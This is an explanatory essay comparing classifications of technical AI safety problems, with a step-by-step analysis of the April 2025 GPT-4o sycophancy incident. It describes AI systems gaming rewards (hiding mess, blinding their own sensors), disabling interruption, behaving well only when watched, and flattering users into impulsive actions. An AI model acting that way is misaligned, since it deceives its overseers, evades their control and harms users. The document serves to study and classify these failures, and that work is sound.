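# Classifications of technical AI safety problems and how they are used to analyse deployed systems

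## The five problems and the terms needed to use them

Classifications of technical AI safety problems sort the ways an AI system can cause harm its designer did not intend. Researchers use them to decide what to study, investigators use them to work out why a system failed, and people who keep records of failures use them to count each kind. Much of this work goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), a paper by a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It lists five problems: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. These names are easy to misapply, and understanding them requires a few terms from machine learning.

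### How a learning system gets its behaviour

An ordinary computer program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a learning system gets its behaviour from examples or practice. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up following. The model consists of layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm changes the strength of those connections to improve its performance.

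To improve, the algorithm needs a measure of performance, which the designer has to supply. This measure is the objective function, the formula or signal that training teaches the system to maximise. For a program that sorts photographs, it might be the share of labels that are correct. For a cleaning robot, it might be the number of messes removed. The designer wants the robot to clean the office without breaking anything or annoying anyone, but that goal is informal and much too complex to write as a formula. The designer therefore usually settles for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The amount of visible dirt on the floor is a proxy for cleanliness, but a poor one if the robot can hide dirt under the rug.

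In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more frequent. The reward serves as the objective function. Because the system isn't given the correct action for each situation, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration. Each action can also change the system's next situation, so an early mistake may harm much of what follows. Reinforcement learning is now a regular stage in training language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two common forms, in which developers reward either outputs that people prefer or correct answers in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. Human preference is a proxy, since a person can like an answer that is wrong.

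Training is the stage in which developers adjust the system, and deployment is its use for real work. The two can overlap, since developers keep adjusting many systems after release and a robot may keep learning during use. The distinction still matters for safety because, before deployment, developers can test a system only on the situations they thought to include.

### Accidents, misuse and accepted harm

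Amodei and colleagues restrict their list to accidents. In their account, an accident happens when a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. For example, a robot built to wash floors causes an accident if it floods an office while trying to do so.

Ordering the robot to flood a rival's office is misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as people using AI unethically, with malicious use as the clearest case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the user's instruction goes against the developer's intent. The 2016 paper set such cases aside under the name "abuse". It also set aside "security", meaning attacks on a legitimate system from outside, as when a criminal fools a face recognition program.

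A designer may also knowingly accept harm. Suppose the manufacturer knows that the robot's cleaning fluid will slowly ruin carpets but sells the robot anyway. Amodei and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether this is an accident, since they define accidents as "unintended" behaviour in one place and as "unexpected" results in another. The ruined carpets fit only the first definition, because the manufacturer expected them. It is clearer to treat accepted harm separately from accidents, because the fault lies in the decision to sell, and no improvement to the robot's learning would have corrected it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart, though, because the difference depends on what the designer knew.

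Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word "accident" makes harm sound unpredictable when the risk was often obvious and developers did not take it seriously enough. He argued that "misuse" does not fit such cases either, because hardly anyone sets out to cause a catastrophe, and people instead accept some risk to others in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath Krueger's post that people get blamed for accidents all the time. The American presidential commission on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island used the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes seems right, because calling a harm an accident describes what the designer intended and leaves open whether the designer was careless.

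Krueger's complaint about the pair of terms is harder to answer, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a similar one four years earlier. Competition and incentives can cause harm even when no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one. Later classifications often put such harm in a separate category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, lists systemic risks alongside malicious use and malfunctions. The five problems don't cover this kind of harm because they classify only accidents.

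An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the term more narrowly. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* limits "AI incident" to events involving actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard". Unlike "accident", "incident" describes what happened regardless of the designer's aims, so a case of misuse can be an incident without being an accident.

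### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues explain their problems through a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office with ordinary tools.

Suppose this robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward counts only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning harm the robot does during its task to something the objective function leaves out. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also scratch the walls or short out the sockets, and nobody can list everything in advance. The designer could instead penalise any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make.

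Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the objective function in a way that defeats its purpose. If the cleaning robot's reward depends on how little mess it sees, it can raise that reward by cleaning, but also by covering the mess with a sheet or switching off the camera. Unlike the earlier example, in which the box did reach the other side of the room, the task is left undone, and the office stays dirty while the score goes up. Less obvious proxies have the same problem. A designer who notices that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well might reward it for the amount used, and the robot then pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. The robot doesn't have to intend to cheat, because a learning algorithm treats covering the mess as another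 strategy that earns reward.

Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping a system to the true objective when checking it thoroughly is impractical to do often. The discarded phone is an example. The designer knows that the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put phones aside, and the robot could check by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything. But they won't put up with that question after every item, so the robot has to guess between the few answers it gets, and one day it throws away a phone. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the full standard might be how happy a user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but training has to rely on signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user looks pleased on entering the room. Weak oversight also makes the other failures more likely, because a glance from the door might miss the broken vase and the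 covered mess that a close inspection would find.

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing serious harm. A system has to try new actions to find better ones. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) gives the example of a robot that carries rubbish out of the room piece by piece until, by exploring, it finds a small bin indoors and no longer needs to make the trips. But some experiments, such as pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, do more harm than the knowledge gained could justify. Common exploration methods pick an action at random now and then, or assume the best about untried actions, and neither approach steers the system away from danger. A designer can forbid the robot from touching the socket, which works as long as the dangers are few and the designer knows them all beforehand.

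The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. Cleaning methods that were safe when the robot worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives the reverse example, in which harsh materials that suited factory floors do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that has never met a pet may try to wash one with soap. The harm comes from the mismatch between training and use, and it is worse when the system gives no sign of it. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its wrong answers. In the paper, the goal is therefore a system that often performs well under new conditions and can tell when it is performing badly.

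### Three origins

A classification's dividing principle is the question it uses to separate its classes. Amodei and colleagues ask where in the design process things went wrong, and they identify three origins.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, so they would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Better learning may make the harm worse, since a more capable robot will find the sheet sooner.

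In failures of oversight, by contrast, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but frequent evaluation is impractical. The robot throws the phone in the bin because it extrapolates badly from a small number of checks.

Unsafe exploration and distributional shift arise even when the objective is right. A robot with perfect beliefs about the world would pursue that objective without harm, but the actual robot acts on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple for its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes this group more narrowly in its abstract, as undesirable behaviour "during the learning process". That fits the wet mop example, but the accident on the factory floor may happen long after training has ended. The fuller description covers both examples and makes clear that the problems are grouped by the cause of the harm,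 regardless of when it occurs.

The origins are easy to tell apart in the examples because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" specifies what each objective contains. In a real system, an analyst has to find this out. When the robot washes a pet with soap, the cause is distributional shift if the objective function already penalised harm to animals and the robot failed to recognise one. If the objective had no term for animals, the harm is a side effect. An analyst cannot tell which from the damage alone, so diagnosis requires a series of questions about the system's design.

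### What a classification is for

The 2016 list was a plan for research. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) introduced the five problems as long-term questions, "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Public discussion of AI risk had been largely speculative, and the list gave machine learning researchers topics they could run experiments on straight away.

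Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives can be studied as a general problem, rather than only as individual mistakes for each designer to fix. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any indoor job, they argued, so a painting robot could reuse what a cleaning robot has learned about avoiding it. Wrong objectives also have recurring causes, such as a robot's partial view of the room it is supposed to clean. Every classification of failures needs some premise like this, because without shared causes the classes would only be labels. In 2016 the evidence for shared causes consisted mostly of examples, and Amodei and colleagues called their own treatment of wrong objectives exploratory.

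*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also named three trends that would make the problems more pressing: wider use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. All three have since continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that browse the web and operate computers with little human supervision, and notes that models now find loopholes in evaluations more often than they did a year earlier.

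The classes are harder to use for diagnosis than for planning research, because any of the five problems can cause the same damage. Suppose office staff find a vase broken by a cleaning robot. The robot's objective may not have mentioned vases. The robot may get reward for every mess it clears, and have broken the vase to create one. It may have mistaken the vase for rubbish because nobody had time to check its choices, or swung the mop in a new way to see what would happen. Or it may have trained in rooms without vases. Each cause needs a different repair. Training in more varied rooms would help in the last case, but it wouldn't stop the robot from getting reward for clearing messes it had made.

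Counting incidents requires an even stricter classification, because if two people file the same broken vase under different classes, the totals depend on who did the filing. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) overlap and do not cover everything. The overlap and gaps do little harm when the purpose is choosing safeguards, as theirs is, because a developer who faces a mixed case can apply both sets. Someone compiling a table of incidents has to decide whether a mixed case counts once, twice or in a column of its own, and the five problems of 2016 came with no rule for that.

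## How the classifications were built and how to choose one

Between 2014 and 2026, researchers proposed at least ten general classifications of AI safety problems. They divided the problems differently, mostly because they wanted to use the classes for different purposes.

Three tests help in comparing the schemes. Classes are exclusive if no case fits two of them, and complete if every case within the scheme's scope fits at least one. The third test is whether two analysts with the same facts would choose the same class, because definitions that are exclusive and complete on paper can still be hard to apply.

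### Research agendas from 2014 to 2016

The earliest lists were meant to help researchers choose what to work on. In late 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, published the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. MIRI staff chose topics they believed were tractable, uncrowded and focused, and that could not be left for earlier AI systems to solve. These criteria are useful for choosing projects but little help in working out why a system failed, because they exclude any problem that enough other people were already studying.

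*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015) came closer to a classification of failures. The article was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. After discussing economics, law and ethics, it divides computer science research on robust AI into four areas, each matched to a way a system can fail to perform as desired. Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system correctly, validity whether they built the right system, security whether outsiders can manipulate it, and control whether people can still correct it once it is running.

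The form of a proof shows the difference between verification and validity. Engineers who verify a system prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second case with a textbook example in which engineers require a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, when they should have required a clean floor. The robot can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again.

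Validity therefore covers both a false φ, which resembles distributional shift, and a wrong ψ, which is a wrong objective. The 2016 list treats these as separate problems. Grouping them makes sense for an engineer who needs reminding that a proof doesn't settle whether a system is safe, but it makes less sense for an investigator. More varied training data might help with a false φ, but it wouldn't fix a wrong ψ like the vacuum cleaner's.

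MIRI announced its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), on 27 July 2016 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). This was the month after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, although the agenda is sometimes taken for a forerunner of that paper. The agenda sorts research by two aims. Value specification means making it easier to write down the intended goal, and error tolerance means designing systems that behave safely even when the goal is slightly wrong. Taylor and colleagues admit that the line between the two can be "blurry", because people also value protection from programmers' mistakes, so a full statement of human values would already include some error tolerance. They also say that their eight topics are not exhaustive.

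Taylor and colleagues' topic "inductive ambiguity identification" combines problems that Amodei and colleagues separate. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it by retelling a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A better system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud and request clarification. The topic also covers cases where the training data leave open what people want. Amodei and colleagues would class the tank case as distributional shift and at least part of the uncertainty about people's wishes as scalable oversight.

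MIRI's announcement also contains a chart that matches topics across the agendas, though MIRI warns that some matches are very rough. Side effects, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift all appear under "error tolerance". Reward hacking appears under "high reliability", because MIRI's researchers traced it to goals defined by sensor readings. For example, a system that must put a sandwich in a room might check its work with a camera and a scale. It could then put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. Taylor and colleagues argue that better sensors won't solve this for very capable systems, which need goals about the world itself. Amodei and colleagues group reward hacking with side effects, since both begin with a wrong objective. Both groupings are reasonable, but they lead to different research.

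### A seam in the five problems

The 2016 paper is also inconsistent about the source of distributional shift. The abstract places it "during the learning process", while the body attributes it to poor data or an insufficiently expressive model. Later in the body, Amodei and colleagues return to the narrower wording, describing safe exploration and distributional shift as problems that "arise as part of the learning process".

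The difference hardly matters for research planning. But an analyst should classify failures by their cause, because the narrower wording leaves no class for a system that fails only after all learning has stopped.

Scalable oversight is similarly difficult to classify. The overview gives it a separate origin, but Amodei and colleagues later count it, "to a lesser extent", among the problems of a wrong objective. A designer who can't run the full evaluation every time trains on a signal that is easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks pleased, and that signal then works as the objective. Analysts can therefore disagree about whether the designer knew the right objective but couldn't check it often enough, or wrote down the wrong one. The paper gives no rule for choosing between these readings.

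Amodei and colleagues leave out more than misuse and security. They list privacy, fairness, transparency and policy as related problems that need work elsewhere.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind made one of these boundaries exact in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built a set of simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells in which a learning agent moves one step at a time. The agent learns from a reward function, R. The researchers hid a second function, R\*, from the agent and used it to score what they actually wanted, including safety. A failure is a specification problem if R and R\* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same.

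The specification problems are side effects, reward gaming (another name for reward hacking), safe interruptibility and the absent supervisor. An agent lacks safe interruptibility if it learns to prevent people from switching it off. The absent supervisor problem is that an agent may behave well only while someone watches. The robustness problems are distributional shift, safe exploration, hostile or friendly interference by others, and changes the agent makes to its own program.

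One world closely resembles the covered mess example. The agent should water tomato plants by walking over them, and at each step every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. R counts the tomatoes that look watered, and R\* counts those that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that puts it over its head sees every plant as watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to use the bucket and earned high reward while the tomatoes dried out.

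In the lava world, by contrast, R and R\* match. The agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and the bridge moves by one cell between training and testing. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step loses one. After a million steps of training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the shifted world and A2C averaged −78.5, and the agents sometimes ran straight at the lava.

Leike and colleagues used this division to suggest that safety research should prioritise specification. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, so training pushes it towards robustness, but an agent with a faulty reward function has no incentive to correct it. The argument about incentives is good, although an incentive to be robust won't help an agent whose first mistake destroys it.

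The two-way division is exact only because Leike and colleagues wrote R\* themselves. They point out that a real system's R\* exists only in the designer's wishes. An analyst therefore has to reconstruct it from documents and interviews. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model), formal verification, problems with several agents, and scalable oversight, all of which they considered important but harder to build as grids.

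In 2018 Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the gridworlds, and colleagues added a third class, assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the description of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, credits them with the division and defines its parts. Specification is defining the system's purpose, robustness is designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance is monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation. Assurance therefore covers interpretability, which had no place in the earlier two classes. The workshop's organisers also put fairness under specification and privacy under assurance, but they don't mention scalable oversight by name.

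Interruptibility moved from specification to assurance. In the gridworld version, the agent has to pass a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped, but it can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption. This could be called a specification problem, because the reward omitted the designer's wish to keep the off switch working, or an assurance problem, because people lost control of the system. Both labels are correct, since specification and robustness concern why a system misbehaves, while assurance concerns whether anyone can find out and step in. A robot that hides dirt for a month without anyone noticing has failed on both specification and assurance.

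CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, restated the three classes for policy readers and described assurance more narrowly, as making a system easy for its operators to analyse and understand. An off switch that doesn't work fits the workshop's definition better than CSET's. CSET also excluded how to integrate AI systems into existing networks and how to train operators, both of which can determine whether a sound model does harm.

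### Sorting by remedy

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was written as a new roadmap after the arrival of large language models. It divides the field into four areas according to what researchers can do about a hazard. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means steering the system towards good objectives. Systemic safety means reducing the hazards around a system, for example by using machine learning to defend computer networks or to help institutions make better decisions. The classification covers more than accidents, since robustness includes resisting attacks on a model and monitoring includes detecting malicious users.

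A classification by remedy is hard to apply when a problem needs several remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues put proxy gaming, which is close to reward hacking, under alignment, but write that advances in robustness and monitoring are key to reducing it. They reason that if a neural network scores the cleaning robot's work, training pushes the robot to find that network's errors, much as an attacker would, so the network has to resist attack. A detector for unusual behaviour might also notice the sheet on the floor. A research director can learn from this that three teams should talk to each other, but a person filling in an incident form has to choose among three categories. Hendrycks and colleagues call their treatment of systemic safety "nonexhaustive" and leave policy and governance to others.

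*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a much stricter version of the same idea, defining a failure mode as the set of all incidents that one concrete guardrail would detect or prevent. To count as concrete, a guardrail must name a specific check or gate, among other things. Two labels stay separate if a guardrail against one would let the other's incidents through. This gives analysts something definite to argue about, but it also makes the classes very fine and ties them to the available tools. For example, a check for sheets on the floor would catch the robot that covers the mess but miss the one that switches off its camera, so reward hacking would split into at least two failure modes, although both come from the same bad reward.

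### Sorting by responsibility

*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies harm to whole societies by whose actions led to it, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell wanted the scheme to be complete, so they took their method from fault tree analysis in safety engineering. An engineer starts from the event to avoid and repeatedly splits the possibilities, using questions whose answers cover every case, so that the final categories also cover every case.

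Critch and Russell acknowledge that a complete taxonomy can still be worthless, as it would be if it sorted every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. The first type in their taxonomy does reveal a new risk, which is harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible. An example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell fault an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy (2015) for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. The definition of an accident used for the five problems has the same limit, because it also starts from a designer with a task in mind.

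The other five types in *TASRA* depend on what the creators intended and whether the technology served those intentions. Sorting failures this way leaves out technical detail. If one company's product fails through reward hacking and another's through distributional shift, and neither company meant any harm, a reader can't distinguish the two failures by the companies' intentions.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out four risk areas in 2025, also distinguished largely by intent. In misuse, the user wants something harmful. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against the developer's wishes, whereas in a mistake it does harm without knowing. Structural risks arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault, as in the flash crash. To tell misalignment from a mistake, an analyst has to decide what the system knew, and for a simple cleaning robot that question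 may have no good answer.

### Schemes for AI agents in 2026

Newer schemes often concern agents built on language models, which use software tools to carry out long series of actions. *AgentDoG* (2026) criticises earlier lists for mixing their criteria, which makes labels overlap. For example, a flat list might contain both "privacy harm", a result, and "wrong tool settings", a way of failing. An agent that emails a medical file to the wrong address because of a bad setting would fit both.

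*AgentDoG* gives each case three labels, for where the risk came from, how it appeared in what the agent did, and what damage followed. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent records for testing safety tools, uses the same arrangement, with 8 sources of risk, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm. This solves the problem of the broken vase, where one kind of damage has many possible causes, because damage and cause have separate labels. But there are 1,120 possible combinations (8 × 14 × 10), and two analysts can disagree on any of the three labels. The 14 failure modes in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describe what an outsider can see in a record, such as incorrect tool parameters or a failure to check a tool's output, and they do not include reward hacking.

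*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) replaces a general list with a program that reads the records of one particular system and writes failure codes for it. The codes fall under three fixed headings: failures of the whole system, of a particular role within it, and of the subject it works on. The paper avoids saying that the program "infers" a taxonomy, because it holds that there is no true taxonomy to find. That seems right about lists, since several can be useful at once. This doesn't make the cause of a given failure a matter of choice, because the choice of list doesn't affect whether retraining the robot in more varied rooms stops the breakages. Codes written for one system are hard to compare with those written for another.

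These classifications cover only part of the field. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) groups taxonomies by where they locate the failure: in the structure of a person's action, in a stage of the system's life cycle, or in whether the system works as advertised.

### One case in every scheme

The example of a covered mess shows how far the schemes differ. Suppose a robot gets more reward when its camera sees less mess. It lays a sheet over a spill, and its reward goes up. The designer wanted a clean floor and had not thought of sheets. The example involves one robot in one office, and nobody attacked or misused it.

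| Scheme | What separates the classes | Class of the covered mess | Where analysts might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | The way a system fails to perform as desired | Validity | Hardly at all, since the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner is nearly the same case |
| Amodei and colleagues | Where in the design process things went wrong | Reward hacking | Scalable oversight, if the designer knew the camera was a poor check and could afford nothing better |
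| Taylor and colleagues | Which line of research would help | Generalizable environmental goals | The topic concerns stating goals, but MIRI's chart lists it under high reliability |
| Leike and colleagues | Whether R equals R\* | Specification (reward gaming) | Only over what the designer wanted |
| ICLR workshop | Defining the purpose, withstanding disturbance, or monitoring and control | Specification (reward hacking) | Assurance as well, if nobody could tell that the floor was dirty |
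| Hendrycks and colleagues | What researchers do about the hazard | Alignment (proxy gaming) | Robustness or monitoring, where the main remedies lie |
| *TASRA* | Who is responsible, and whether they acted together and deliberately | Outside the scope | Whether the same fault in millions of robots would harm society |
| Shah and colleagues | Largely who intends harm, and what the system knows | Misalignment or mistake | Whether the robot "knew" that the designer would object |
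| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Source, failure mode and harm, labelled separately | Internal failure; procedural deviation or inaction; functional harm | The failure mode could also be misleading information |

The case is easy to place in schemes that classify problems by objective. It is harder to place in schemes based on remedies, because there are several, or on what the system knows, because a simple robot may not know anything.

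### Overlap, gaps and agreement

Only two of these schemes have mutually exclusive categories by construction. The endpoints of a decision tree can't overlap if each question has separate answers, and R either equals R\* or doesn't. The gridworlds test one problem at a time, but a real system can have a bad reward function and also break down in unfamiliar rooms. An incident with two causes will need two labels or a rule about which cause comes first.

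Completeness is rarer, and most of the researchers disclaim it. Critch and Russell do claim it, although they describe their first type partly as a hedge in case the other five miss something. The division by R and R\* is also complete in a narrow sense, since every failure of a single agent with a definable R\* falls on one side or the other. But it gives very little information about each failure, and it can't classify the flash crash, because no designer's wishes covered the whole market. Adding a class called "other" makes any list complete, so a better measure is how many real cases end up in that class.

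Analysts may disagree about how to classify a problem, since even researchers with the definitions in front of them made different choices. They put interruptibility under specification in one scheme and under assurance in its successor, and they grouped reward hacking with side effects in one agenda but separated the two in another. Some of this variation arose because Leike and colleagues had no assurance class to use. But an analyst who works from a newspaper report will know far less than these researchers did about how the system works. Analysts should agree most easily when the deciding question has a documented answer, such as what the reward function counted. They will disagree more often about what a company intended or a model knew. People who compile incident databases therefore need written coding rules in addition to definitions.

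### Which scheme to use

Diagnosis best starts by comparing R, what the system's objective rewarded, with R\*, what the designer wanted, and checking whether the harmful behaviour scored well. The analyst can then use the five problems to narrow down the cause, provided they identify distributional shift by its cause and treat oversight as a separate possibility. Assurance works better as an extra question, about whether anyone could have noticed the failure and stopped it in time, than as a rival class. If the system is a language model agent and the analyst has its complete record, the three labels of *AgentDoG* are worth adding because they separate the damage from the cause.

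Overlap between categories matters less to research planners. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security and let them select more than one top-level category, and overlap does no harm there. For a broad programme, the four areas of Hendrycks and colleagues are the most practical, since each corresponds to work that a team can take on. A narrower class can help planners describe a bet on a particular approach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes that systems can learn users' intentions accurately enough to avoid various specification problems in practice. Naming that family of problems makes clear what the approach would solve if it worked, and that safe exploration, for example, would need other work.

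Classifications that divide problems by responsibility are better for policymakers, who mostly need to know who a rule should apply to. A law can place duties on a developer, a user or a whole industry, and misuse calls for different duties from a mistake. Someone writing technical requirements into such a law will still need the categories of specification, robustness and assurance, because an engineer can't work out what to test from a duty to "prevent accidents".

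## Classifying one incident step by step

An analyst should write down the facts of an incident before choosing a class for it, because an early choice makes some facts look important and others easy to ignore. Five entries are enough to start:

- what the designer wanted the system to do
- what the written objective counted
- who checked the results, how often and by what test
- what data or situations the system met in training
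- who suffered harm, and of what kind

Each entry needs a source, and where nobody has published the answer the analyst should write "unknown" instead of guessing. The entry for the objective should give the formula that produced the score, rather than the designer's intention. A company's published principles describe what its staff wanted, so they can't substitute for that formula. If a system was trained on one reward and later tested with a different scoring rule, the record should include both objectives.

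### Five questions in order

The middle three questions follow the three origins that Amodei and colleagues describe.

1. Was the harm unintended? If the case is misuse or accepted harm, the five problems don't cover it.
2. Would the written objective produce the harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data? Imagine a learner that always finds the highest-scoring behaviour. If that learner would still do the harm, the objective is wrong. The class is side effects if the harm fell on something the objective left out, and reward hacking if the score rose without the intended result.
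3. Did the designer have a correct check but use it too seldom? If so, the class is scalable oversight.
4. Would correct beliefs about the world have prevented the harm? If so, the class is unsafe exploration when the system was trying something out, and distributional shift when it met unfamiliar inputs.
5. What is left over? The analyst lists whatever the earlier answers don't explain.

Several things can go wrong in the same incident, so the procedure continues after a yes to one question. It still helps to ask about the objective before beliefs, because accurate beliefs only make a system better at pursuing a wrong objective. Questions about checks come in between because a shortage of checks often explains why the designer settled for a poor objective. Each class also has more exact tests, which matter when a first answer is doubtful.

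When several classes apply, the record needs one main class and a list of contributing ones. The main class is for the failure that led the system to produce the harmful behaviour in the first place, and the contributing classes are for failures that made the behaviour last, spread or do more damage. This is more useful than choosing as the main class the failure whose repair would have prevented the harm. A thorough enough check would stop nearly anything, so that rule would class almost every incident as a failure of oversight.

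If a cleaning robot hides a spill under a sheet and nobody lifts the sheet for a month, the main class is reward hacking, and oversight is a contributing class. Oversight is the main class only when a shortage of checks caused the behaviour, as with the robot that threw away a phone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained why the company had withdrawn the update. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025.

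Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, criticised OpenAI's shorter account as "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The level of detail affects the classification. In the shorter account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests a problem with the objective. Only the longer account describes the tests before launch, which an analyst needs to know about to judge the oversight.

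| Entry | What the two accounts contain |
|---|---|
| Intention | A default personality that felt more intuitive and worked better across tasks. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written principles for model behaviour, discourages sycophancy. |
| Written objective | A weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The weights are unknown. |
| Checks | Automated tests, safety tests, conversations with internal experts, and a trial with a small number of users. No launch test measured sycophancy. |
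| Training | Practice on model answers, then reinforcement learning. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. |
| Harm | Replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but the number harmed is unknown. |

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users, but it is less clear whether the company knowingly accepted that it would. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Launching the update despite this vague warning may have been careless, but the case counts as an accident because OpenAI did not foresee the harm and go ahead anyway.

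The next step is to imagine a perfect learner trained on the same mix of signals. OpenAI believes that the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

If user approval is weighted too heavily, a flattering reply can score higher than a frank one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.2w overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank reply scores higher when w is below 0.4. Above that, a perfect learner flatters, and more user ratings would only make it more certain that flattery scores higher.

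The objective was therefore wrong. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but the replies got worse by OpenAI's own standards. The incident is mainly a case of reward hacking, because the score rose without the intended result.

In the shorter account, OpenAI writes that qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects", which could mislead an analyst. The phrase there has its ordinary meaning of an unwelcome result, but the class of side effects covers only cases where the task goes well while something else suffers. The class would fit if GPT-4o had given honest, useful advice and some users had come to rely on it so heavily that they stopped seeing friends. OpenAI does mention emotional over-reliance as a concern, so an analyst with evidence of such cases could add side effects as a contributing class.

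OpenAI also had a better check than the ratings. Its internal experts talk with each new model before launch and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec requires. They can't score every reply in training, so training relied on signals that were easier to collect. The company's researchers were already studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The incident was therefore partly a scalable oversight problem. The decision to launch despite the testers' doubts was not, because the check had taken place and people chose to give more weight to the trial users' reactions.

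Better beliefs would not have prevented the harm, because a model that predicted exactly which replies people would approve of would flatter them more accurately. Exploration doesn't fit either, since the harm came from the finished model in ordinary use. There is a weak argument for distributional shift, because OpenAI says that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. This new use made flattery more dangerous, but there is no sign in either account that the model was frank on familiar subjects and flattered people only on new ones.

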